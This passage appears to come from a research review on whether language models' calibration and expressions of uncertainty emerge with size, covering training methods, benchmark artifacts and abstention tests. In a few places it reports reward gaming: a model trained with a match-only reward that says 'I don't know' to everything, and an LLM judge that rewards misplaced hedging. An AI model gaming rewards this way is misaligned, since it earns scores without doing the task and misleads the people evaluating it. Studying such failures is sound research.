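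In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) found no separate path for uncertain answers in models of 7B to 13B parameters. They used a refined version of the logit lens to follow the probability of the chosen option through the layers of five models on multiple-choice questions. This probability rose abruptly at similar layers whether the answer was right or wrong, although it ended somewhat lower for wrong answers. They tracked answer letters instead of words of doubt, so they could have missed the kind of signal seen in the 1B-scale models.

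Zhao and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B and found stronger evidence about how high stated confidence arises. They showed a model its own wrong answer and measured how strongly it favored high numbers over low ones when stating its confidence. They then replaced the wrong answer with the right one, selected cases in which this sharply lowered confidence, and traced which parts of the model caused the difference. Most of these parts were in the middle and late layers. Removing fewer than 1% of the connections between the model's parts eliminated about three quarters of its preference for high numbers.

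These parts did not seem to respond to whether an answer was true. Qwen2.5-3B had high confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. Replacing its original wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer lowered confidence almost as much as replacing it with the right one.

Zhao and colleagues then weakened the effect of these parts while the model stated its confidence. On PopQA, this lowered ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama-3.2-3B. They did not report AUROC, so the effect on discrimination is unknown.

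*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes uninformative stated confidence as a failure to read out information the model already has. It notes that probes can reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence is close to chance. If this description is right, training might help a small model state that information without making the model larger.

### Which claim about emergence the results support

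Shen's results support only a limited version of the claim that the gap between confidence and accuracy closes with size. The size at which it closes depends on the benchmark, and a correction with two fitted numbers can close most of it at 0.5B parameters.

There is weaker evidence that larger models begin to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. AUROC for stated confidence rises gradually in some families, but it remains low at 14B and changes with the prompt. Nguyen found better discrimination in the token probabilities of 7B and 8B models, but the results don't include smaller models from the same families, so we can't tell at what size it begins.

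These results don't show models beginning to express uncertainty at any size up to 14B. Cacioli notes that other researchers found more varied stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B, so a change above 14B remains possible. A researcher could test for one by giving Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B the same prompt and the same questions, using only questions that none of them can answer.

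## Separating a limit of size from a lack of training

Small instruction-tuned models usually state high confidence whether they are right or wrong. They may be too small to do better, or they may never have had the right training. A researcher can test which explanation is right by training them. If a 1.5B model learns to tell its right answers from its wrong ones in a few hours, with no added parameters, then its size did not cause the earlier failure.

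If training makes a model calibrated, the result rules out a size limit for that model on questions like those in the test. A failure is weaker evidence, because the method may have been poor or the examples too few. A size limit becomes plausible if several methods work on a large model and fail on a smaller one from the same family.

Training can lower ECE just by teaching a model to state lower confidence every time, so the test needs AUROC, measured on new questions. Accuracy should also stay about the same, because a model that has learned new facts or a new answer format has different errors to detect.

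### How one training method works

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained Qwen2.5 models with a method called ESMA. Most training calculates how each parameter should change. ESMA instead tries random changes and keeps more of the ones that help. Each round has four steps:

1. A program makes 32 copies of the model and adds a little random noise to every parameter.
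2. Each copy answers 256 trivia questions. In a separate conversation, it replies "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it knows the answer to each one.
3. A copy earns 2 points for a right answer and a "Yes", 1 for a right answer and a "No", 1 for a wrong answer and a "No", and 0 for a wrong answer and a "Yes".
4. The program averages the noise from all the copies, weighted by their scores, and adds a small multiple of the result to the original model.

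Suppose three copies average 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per question. The program rescales these scores to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the model moves towards the third copy's noise and away from the first copy's. Park and colleagues ran 750 rounds, which took less than four hours for the 1.5B model on two A100 chips.

The points for right answers keep the model from earning reward by avoiding the questions. When the researchers rewarded only whether the "Yes" or "No" matched the result, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, which made "No" correct every time.

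### Results from 1.5B to 14B

The table shows results on TriviaQA. AUROC uses the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of "Yes" replies and errors.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before | 43% | 0.67 | 58% | 50% |
| 1.5B, after | 42% | 0.75 | 58% | 23% |
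| 3B, before | 36% | 0.60 | 23% | 15% |
| 3B, after | 51% | 0.75 | 71% | 31% |
| 7B, before | 50% | 0.68 | 48% | 24% |
| 7B, after | 61% | 0.75 | 81% | 47% |

The 3B model had the lowest AUROC before training, 0.601, so discrimination did not rise steadily with size even then. After training, the three models' AUROCs were within 0.01 of each other.

The 1.5B model is the clearest case because its accuracy hardly changed. After training, its rate of "Yes" responses stayed the same for questions it got right but fell by more than half for questions it got wrong. Its AUROC was then higher than the 0.71 of Qwen2.5-14B before training.

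The 3B model's gain is harder to interpret because its accuracy also rose, by 15 percentage points. It started less accurate than the 1.5B model, which suggests trouble with the prompt more than missing knowledge. But Park and colleagues also trained it with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy stayed at 35%, while its type 2 d′, which compares the "Yes" rates for right and wrong answers, rose from 0.29 to 0.87.

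Qwen1.5-14B and Qwen2.5-14B are the same size, but the older Qwen1.5-14B began with a type 2 d′ of 0.21, about the same as Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Qwen2.5-14B began with 0.90. After ESMA, Qwen1.5-14B reached 0.88 and Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.95. The older model's low starting score therefore reflected how its developers had trained it, not its size.

The ability also seems to require only a limited adjustment. The 1.5B model achieved about three quarters of its improvement with only the largest 10% of the parameter changes applied.

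### How far the training carries over

Park and colleagues used an existing method that trains a model to give confidences matching its accuracy, and the result was very different from ESMA's. ECE fell from 0.80 to 0.08 at 1.5B, from 0.73 to 0.02 at 3B and from 0.61 to 0.04 at 7B, but AUROC rose by only 0.03 to 0.04. The training therefore closed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy at all three sizes but did little to improve the models' ability to find their errors.

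ESMA may have the opposite weakness. Saying "Yes" earns more points on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so the scoring doesn't encourage a confidence of 0.6 or 0.7. The models' confidences moved towards 0 and 1, and Park and colleagues report no ECE for them.

The trained models also improved on three other sets of factual questions, again with no steady advantage for the larger models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, however, type 2 d′ after training on trivia alone rose with size, from 0.22 at 1.5B to 0.39 at 3B and 0.53 at 7B. Size may affect how far the skill carries over to questions that need reasoning, although this evidence comes from only one benchmark and three models.

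Another test used a prompt absent from training, which told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Park and colleagues measured how often a model either answered correctly or declined a question it had got wrong when forced to answer. The 1.5B model's share rose from 52% to 65% after ESMA but only to 55% after GRPO. The 3B model's share rose from 60% to 78% after ESMA and to 65% after GRPO. The ESMA result shows that the skill can carry over to a new prompt at 1.5B, though a researcher who had tried only GRPO might have concluded that this happens only from 3B upwards.

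To test whether the models said "Yes" whenever a name looked familiar, the researchers also taught the 1.5B model half of the question-and-answer pairs in FictionalQA, a dataset about invented events, and then ran ESMA on ordinary trivia. Type 2 d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This control is incomplete because the model had seen the taught questions and could have said "Yes" to wording it recognized.

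### Rewarding a 4B model for honest confidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematical problems. They first told the model a confidence threshold t and asked it to answer only if its confidence was above t. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost t / (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 0.75.

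This version failed. The model declined about as often at every threshold, and too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess is not penalized.

The researchers then had the model state a confidence p with each answer. A program worked out what the model would earn at every threshold if it declined whenever p was too low, using penalties rescaled to stay between −1 and 1. Averaging over all thresholds gives a simple formula:

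reward = 2p − p² for a right answer, and −p² for a wrong one

If the model states a probability p and its chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by stating its true chance. The reward that Guo and colleagues used instead pushes an ideal model towards stating 0 or 1.

The table compares the 4B model with two larger models that received only a prompt asking for their confidence. BeyondAIME contains 100 very hard math problems, and SimpleQA contains obscure factual questions. The ECE values use a smoothed version of the metric that needs no bins.

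| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | BeyondAIME AUROC | BeyondAIME ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA AUROC | SimpleQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 54.5% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

On the mathematical problems, the trained 4B model was much better than GPT-5 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, though it solved far fewer problems. This comparison shows how much training can help, but it doesn't show that small models have an advantage, because GPT-5 did not have the same training. Part of the gain came from extra practice at mathematics, since rewarding the 4B model only for right answers raised its AUROC to 0.79.

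SimpleQA tests whether the skill carries over to factual questions. AUROC improved on it too, but the model remained well behind GPT-5 and badly overconfident. It answered about 6% of the questions correctly, so stating 6% confidence for every answer would have brought its ECE close to 0. Wu and colleagues' results show that 4B is enough for the skill in mathematics, but not where a threshold might lie, because they trained only one size.

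### Training a model to report its own consistency

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google (2026) trained models towards a different target. They mainly rewarded a model when its confidence in each sentence matched how consistently it gave the same information across sampled replies. The model also predicted how well its confidences would match this consistency. Among replies that already did well, the training gave more weight to those with accurate predictions.

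After training on 2,000 questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score for this match rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The researchers report similar gains for Qwen3 models of 1.7B and 4B. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them.

These results suggest that even a 1.7B model can learn to express the uncertainty it has. The scores do not measure whether a model can find its errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample would get a perfect score by stating 100% confidence.

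*SAGE* (2026) reports that training lowered the ECE and Brier score of Qwen2.5 models at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. Its main experiments use the 1.5B model, partly because models that are too strong leave less room to see an improvement.

### What trained confidence follows

A model can learn to give useful confidence estimates without learning to recognize its mistakes. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, most with 3B to 9B parameters, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They then tested whether the predictions tracked accuracy or only consistency, meaning how strongly a model favors one option.

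consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's option probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to Sydney as Australia's capital and 0.01 to each of three other cities, including Canberra. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy on this question, measured as the probability of the right option, is 0.01.

The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. But the researchers also changed how they measured confidence, from a number the models stated to the output of a probe, so comparing the two correlations does not isolate the effect of training.

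The analysis of the trained models does not depend on that comparison. On medical questions about topics outside the training set, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model was highly confident on many questions for which it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below chance (25%), although its actual accuracy was often lower.

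The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions. Confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But when the researchers gave medical and general science questions to models trained on arithmetic, confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

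Yax and colleagues suggest that models learn their own success rate on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer could. On unfamiliar questions, a model's stated confidence can reflect only how settled its answer is. Because some training text is wrong, a model can be as confident in a falsehood as in a fact, with no internal signal to distinguish them.

This weakens the conclusion a researcher can draw from a rise in AUROC. The model may have learned only to report its consistency, which the researcher could have measured without training, from option probabilities or repeated samples. Trained confidence is evidence that the model learned more only if that confidence outperforms those measures on the same questions. Park and colleagues compared ESMA with other training methods but not with agreement among samples.

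*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of transfer. It trained confidence predictors on 25 to 500 examples from one dataset, tested them on another in the same domain, and averaged the results over five models. It concludes that the predictors are not tied to one dataset. This is compatible with the work of Yax and colleagues, because the signal they found to transfer is consistency.

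### A failed attempt at 0.6B to 2.3B

In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to train small models to check their work and acknowledge uncertainty. Larger models wrote 1,085 examples of this behavior, and Qwen3-0.6B learned to imitate them. An internal draft reported gains of 33.9 points on a test of appropriate uncertainty and 15.3 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Sadasivan rechecked both results before publishing and withdrew them.

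The uncertainty gain came from using different prompts for the trained and original models when a language model judged their replies. The judge had counted hedging phrases from the training examples as good calibration, whether or not they were in the right place. With identical prompts, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original 12.39.

The programming gain came from cutting replies off after 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the original model's score rose from 14.6% to 36.0%, while the trained model's fell slightly, from 29.9% to 28.0%. The short limit had mainly hurt the original model. (Sadasivan blames the trained model's long reasoning for the error, which does not fit these figures.)

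The trained model had learned to use phrases such as "let me reconsider" but had not become better at correcting its answers. When told that its first answer was wrong, it found the right one 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the original model.

Sadasivan also tried to detect errors from the internal activity of Gemma 4 E2B, a model with about 2.3B effective parameters. On cooking questions, the model sounded certain in 91.4% of its right answers and 90.5% of its wrong ones. A simple probe had an AUROC of 0.683 on held-out parts of the original 100 prompts, but only 0.516 on 193 new ones. The new prompts seem to have been harder, since the share of right answers fell from 58% to 28%, and this difference may explain part of the drop in AUROC.

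These failures don't establish a size limit. Sadasivan tested no larger models and notes that rewards based on results, such as whether a program runs, might still work. Imitation is also a poor way to teach self-knowledge, because the examples express doubt where the larger model expressed it, rather than where the small model lacks the answer. ESMA avoids this problem by scoring each model on its own right and wrong answers.

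The choice of method matters even when the training uses the model's own results. Park and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's type 2 d′ from 0.20 to 0.40 by training the model on example "Yes" and "No" replies based on its own accuracy. The score reached 0.70 with GRPO and 0.93 with ESMA. If they had tried only the first method, they might have blamed the model's size for the weak result.

### Whether grading teaches models to guess

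*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) offers a reason why models might lack this training. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. OpenAI's 2025 announcement of the paper gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks score uncertain replies, because adding a few separate tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

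OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, would have scored higher by declining every question. The table shows that grading by accuracy alone can hide a large difference in errors, but not that such grading caused the difference, because the models also differ in other ways.

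Experiments that change only the reward give a better test. When Park and colleagues applied their method to the 1.5B model but rewarded only right answers, type 2 d′ rose only from 0.20 to 0.24. With the combined reward, it reached 0.93. Wu and colleagues found that the 4B model's ECE on BeyondAIME was 0.56 after training that rewarded only right answers and 0.18 after training that also rewarded accurate confidence. Both results support the claim that ordinary grading, which rewards only right answers, doesn't train models to report uncertainty.

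The results give less support to the stronger claim that ordinary grading makes self-knowledge worse, because discrimination improved slightly in both experiments when only right answers earned a reward. A better scoring rule also doesn't guarantee better behavior. The version that told the 4B model its threshold used the kind of penalty Kalai and colleagues propose, and it failed.

The argument also gives no reason to expect a size threshold. Developers grade models of every size on much the same benchmarks, so the argument predicts overconfidence at every size. This fits Shen's finding that models from 0.5B to 14B parameters stated high confidence.

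### Whether small models can know their limits more easily

OpenAI rejects the idea that only large models can avoid hallucinations and suggests that a small model may detect its limits more easily. For example, a small model that has no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some ability must estimate how reliable its answer is. OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

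The point about computation is correct but limited. In remarks published by the software company Arize, Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, explains that a model could give the same average probability every time and still be calibrated, although that would not help anyone find its errors.

The Māori example is also an unusually easy case, because the small model has no knowledge of the subject. On ordinary questions, small models have partial knowledge. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 43% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so it had to assess each question separately, as a larger model does.

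A small model that knows very little may still fail to decline. Park and colleagues gave the 1.5B model general-knowledge questions in other languages before any ESMA training. In Korean, it got 3% right, and its "Yes" or "No" matched the result 73% of the time, so it usually said "No". In Chinese, it got 7% right, but its reply matched the result only 13% of the time, so it must have said "Yes" and then answered wrongly on at least 80% of the questions. Qwen's developer is Chinese, so the model probably knows more than its 7% score reflects, and strict marking may have rejected some right answers.

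ESMA training on English questions did not fix this. In Chinese, the share of matching replies fell from 13% to 8%, although type 2 d′ rose from 0.08 to 0.29. The model became slightly better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its replies still indicated that it could answer nearly all of them.

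## Checking whether a threshold survives a change of benchmark

When a score stays flat across small models and then rises sharply, the cause may lie in the models or in the test. A researcher can often find out which by scoring the same replies another way, changing the questions or adding more models. If the threshold then disappears or moves far, it does not mark the size at which an ability begins.

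### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. A model's loss usually falls smoothly as its number of parameters grows, so its probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly too. But many tasks give credit only if all L tokens of an answer are right. If errors are independent, the score is then roughly:

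accuracy = p^L

Suppose three sizes of model must each recall 20 details about a person.

| Accuracy per detail | Details right, out of 20 | Answers with all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 18 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 0.82 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of details recalled rises by 10%, while the share of perfect answers rises almost sevenfold.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models from 350M to 175B parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answers were long, performance jumped if only exact answers counted, but improved steadily if the same replies were scored by how many tokens were wrong.

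They also generated more test questions, because a short test can make low accuracy look like zero. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of scoring 0 on 100 questions. With more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This pattern suggests that an all-or-nothing score has exaggerated a jump.

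More than 92% of the abilities that earlier work had labeled emergent on BIG-bench appeared under either exact match or a score that gives 1 point if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The researchers also created a jump in small networks that reconstruct pictures. The networks' average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off rose suddenly.

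Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some of the emergent abilities reported in language models are not real, but they do not deny that models can have such abilities. For calibration, their argument applies most directly to measures with a cut-off, such as the share of answers with confidence above 95% or the share of questions a model declines.

### How a cut-off turns falling confidence into sudden abstention

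Suppose models of five sizes answer questions about facts none of them has seen, and each declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 50%. Within each model, confidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Mean confidence | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1% |
| 0.56 | 12% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.44 | 88% |
| 0.38 | 99% |

Mean confidence falls by 0.06 at each step, yet the smallest model almost never declines to answer and the largest almost always does. If the standard deviation of confidence were 0.20, abstention would rise only from 27% to 73%. The jump is therefore sharpest when a model gives nearly the same confidence to every question, as small instruction-tuned models often do. Reporting mean confidence, or abstention at several cut-offs, would show the gradual change.

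In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) observed a similar contrast as models gained experience. They offered each model nine contracts in a row for programming tasks, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate. But its average estimate of its chance of success had fallen much less than its acceptance rate, and its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at recognizing which tasks it would fail. Its profits rose because it declined more often. Researchers who recorded only acceptances could have mistaken this for new self-knowledge.

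### Jumps that remain under other scores

Wei and colleagues had partly answered this argument a year before Schaeffer and colleagues made it. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved even among models whose accuracy was near chance. But they noted that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where a model makes a single choice, so errors cannot build up.

Schaeffer and colleagues respond that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. A model gets no credit for raising the right option's probability from 0.10 to 0.30 if another option has a probability of 0.40.

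Some jumps remain after the score is changed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks where progress is still unpredictable. It also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps, which divides the range of the scores by the typical step between neighboring sizes. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give 85 / 10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent by their standard despite the jump from 20% to 90%. Researchers should therefore plot the scores as well as apply a formula.

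*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that coincide in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. A calibration threshold is likewise more convincing if AUROC, the Brier skill score and mean confidence on unanswerable questions all change at the same model size.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Sharp changes also appear in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples, and inside models during training.

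### Thresholds in training loss instead of size

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them on 12 tasks throughout training. Performance improved from the start on eight tasks, but on the other four, which included MMLU and GSM8K's math problems, the models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right option instead of accuracy.

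Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size. A 6B model trained on 250 billion tokens was near chance on the four tasks, while the 6B model trained on 3 trillion tokens rose above it. A threshold in loss will look like a threshold in size if every model trains on the same number of tokens, but the size at which it appears will change with that number.

Du and colleagues did not measure calibration, but their result suggests plotting calibration scores against training loss as well as model size, for models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. If a small model trained for longer reaches the same score as a large one, the number of parameters did not set the threshold.

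They also showed how a smooth Brier score can mislead. Their version adds up the squared errors for all the options. On questions with four equally common answers, a model that always assigns probability 1 to A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when A is wrong, or 1.5 on average. A model that always assigns 0.25 to each option scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 is not progress at the task.

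Du and colleagues apply this to LaMDA, a family of Google models whose jumps had disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score. Du's group estimates that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown, so there was a threshold that wasn't visible in the smooth curves. This conclusion is less certain because they had to infer how the scores were scaled.

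The same shift could look like calibration emerging. The model that always chooses A has an ECE of 0.75, and the model that spreads its probability evenly has one of 0. Both have an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier skill score for the chosen answer rises from −3 to 0, which still indicates no skill.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A benchmark's average score can stay flat because performance on two parts of it moves in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As training compute grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved, while performance on the easiest improved, got worse and then improved again. Below the threshold the two trends roughly canceled out, and the average began to rise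 at about the point where performance on easy questions improved again.

One hard question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without "doesn't" and 0.18 to the correct option. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse than one that guesses.

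Calibration scores could hide similar trends. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and every model is overconfident on both.

| Model | ECE, easy questions | ECE, hard questions | ECE, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Largest | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In this invented example, overall ECE seems to improve suddenly in the largest model, although calibration on easy questions had been improving all along.

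Wu and Lo's method may exaggerate the pattern, because they sorted questions by difficulty using results from the same models whose trends below the threshold they then measured. If those models tended to answer A, questions whose right answer is A would count as easy. A larger model without that tendency would then seem to do worse on them. Sorting the questions with one set of models and measuring the trends in another would avoid this problem.

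Their results also show that a continuous score has different effects on different benchmarks. It gave a smooth trend on a set of Persian questions but left a sharp rise on MMLU and arithmetic.

### Chance differences between training runs and test questions

Two models of the same size can differ because their training started from different random seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers and tested them on longer sums. The models' results fell into separate clusters under both exact match and a continuous score.

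If 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. That result would look like a threshold even though the success rate rose gradually. Training several models at each size would help distinguish a gradual rise from a threshold, but it is too expensive for most large models.

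The choice of test questions adds its own error. If a model's confidence carries no information, the standard error of its AUROC is about:

√((r + w + 1) / (12 × r × w))

With 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, AUROC has a standard error of 0.04, so a model whose confidence doesn't distinguish between the two will often score anywhere from 0.42 to 0.58. With 20 right answers and 180 wrong ones, the standard error is 0.07, although the total is the same. AUROC is therefore least certain at the two ends of a size comparison, where small models give few right answers and large models give few wrong ones.

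In Shen's results for ARC-Challenge, AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-14B. By this formula, both are clearly above chance. But the difference between them is only about twice its standard error of 0.04, which is modest evidence of a step between the two sizes.

The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that one will look like a threshold by luck. Shen's study has 22 combinations of model and benchmark. If none of the models could discriminate and the results were independent, there would still be a 68% chance of at least one AUROC outside its 95% range. Schaeffer and colleagues raise the same concern about BIG-bench, which has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 model families. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but these figures multiply to 88,000.)

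### Changing the order of the answers

Before testing any models, Shen checked where the right answers appeared in a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. The right answer came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always chose A would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, the right answer was A in 203 questions, B in 223, C in 200 and D in 191, and the same program scored 24.8%.

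Shen did not test the models on the original order, so the effect on them is unknown, but it could be large. Suppose a small model chooses A on 60% of four-option questions regardless of content, guesses at random on the rest, and always states a confidence of 90%. If the right option is always first, its accuracy is 70% and its ECE is 0.20. After the options are shuffled, its accuracy is 25% and its ECE is 0.65. If larger models favor A less, the original order would make small models look better calibrated than they are and could hide a real improvement with size.

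Shuffling the answer options once removes the advantage of always choosing the same letter. Asking each question with every option in every position also shows whether a threshold depends on the order of the options. If the threshold appears for only one order, it reflects a preference for certain positions.

### Limiting replies to valid answers

A model can also fail a test because it does not produce a valid answer. *Contrastive Pretraining Teaches Format Generation, Not Behavioral Knowledge* (2026) describes such a case in models of 3M to 64M parameters, though it measured bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) instead of calibration. With ordinary training, a 7M model scored 0 on both, and the behaviors appeared only at 18M to 34M.

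Two further results suggest that those sizes were not a real limit. Adding pairs of contrasting examples to 5% of the training text raised the 7M model's scores to 0.43 for bias and 0.51 for sycophancy. The threshold disappeared when the researchers considered only the tokens that were valid answers, with every ordinarily trained model from 3M to 64M having the same accuracy of 41.0%.

An earlier version of apparently the same work, *Behavioral Emergence Is a Data Quality Threshold, Not a Scale Threshold* (2026), attributed the improvement to better data. The version published two days later concludes that the added examples mainly taught the models to answer in the right format.

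However, identical accuracy at every size has another possible explanation. If 41.0% of the right answers were "A", a model that always preferred A would score 41.0% without understanding any question. The result does show that the ordinary test mixed two abilities together, but it doesn't show that the 3M model understood the questions.

The same check is easy to run for calibration. If a small model seems unable to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, a researcher can compute AUROC from the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No", even when it would have generated neither word.

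### Questions that have no answer

Better performance on ordinary questions cannot directly raise a model's score on questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions, to test when models decline to answer. Some questions have no known answer, and others contain a false assumption or leave out necessary information. One question gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

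The researchers also made new questions from existing ones. For GSM8K, they deleted everything before the final question of a math problem, which removed the numbers needed to solve it. They also kept the original problems so they could check whether a model declined to answer too often.

The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. Average recall hardly changed from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B and 405B. Performance varied far more between datasets, from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on one set of medical questions.

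A flat average could again hide opposite trends. More accurate models declined to answer more of the math problems that were unanswerable because information was missing, but fewer of the questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. Researchers testing the effect of size should therefore report results for each kind of question separately.

Marking errors probably did not hide a large jump. An 8B model judged whether each reply counted as declining, and it agreed with human markers 88% of the time. If it made errors equally often on both kinds of reply, a real rise in recall from 60% to 70% would be measured as 58% to 65%.

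The smallest models tested had 7B parameters, so the results do not rule out a threshold below that size. Many of the questions also do not test whether a model can detect gaps in what it learned. No model could have learned the dog's weight, so one that requests it has understood the question but has not necessarily detected such a gap.

Training changed abstention more than size did. Two models trained to reason step by step, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, scored 24% lower on abstention, on average, than models of the same size without that training. If the larger models in a comparison have had more reasoning training, that training could hide an improvement due to size.

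### Questions about future events

A model cannot have memorized the outcome of an event that happened after its training. Nel's KalshiBench uses this to remove differences in how much models remember. Its 300 questions are about events that Kalshi, a US prediction market, settled after October 1, 2025, the latest training-data cutoff that any of the five models' developers gave.

The models' accuracy ranged only from 64% to 69%, while always answering "no" would have scored 60%. ECE ranged much more widely, from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2, so differences in accuracy can explain little of the variation. Some of it probably arises because GPT-5.2's confidence sometimes appears to refer to the wrong event. With ten bins and 300 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that used the whole scale would have an average ECE of about 0.06.

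KalshiBench evaluates only large models from different developers, so it does not test for a size threshold. A researcher could reuse its design to do so by giving new forecasting questions to models of every size in one family. But much of the uncertainty would be aleatoric, so good results would show that a model can forecast with suitable caution, not that it recognizes gaps in its knowledge.

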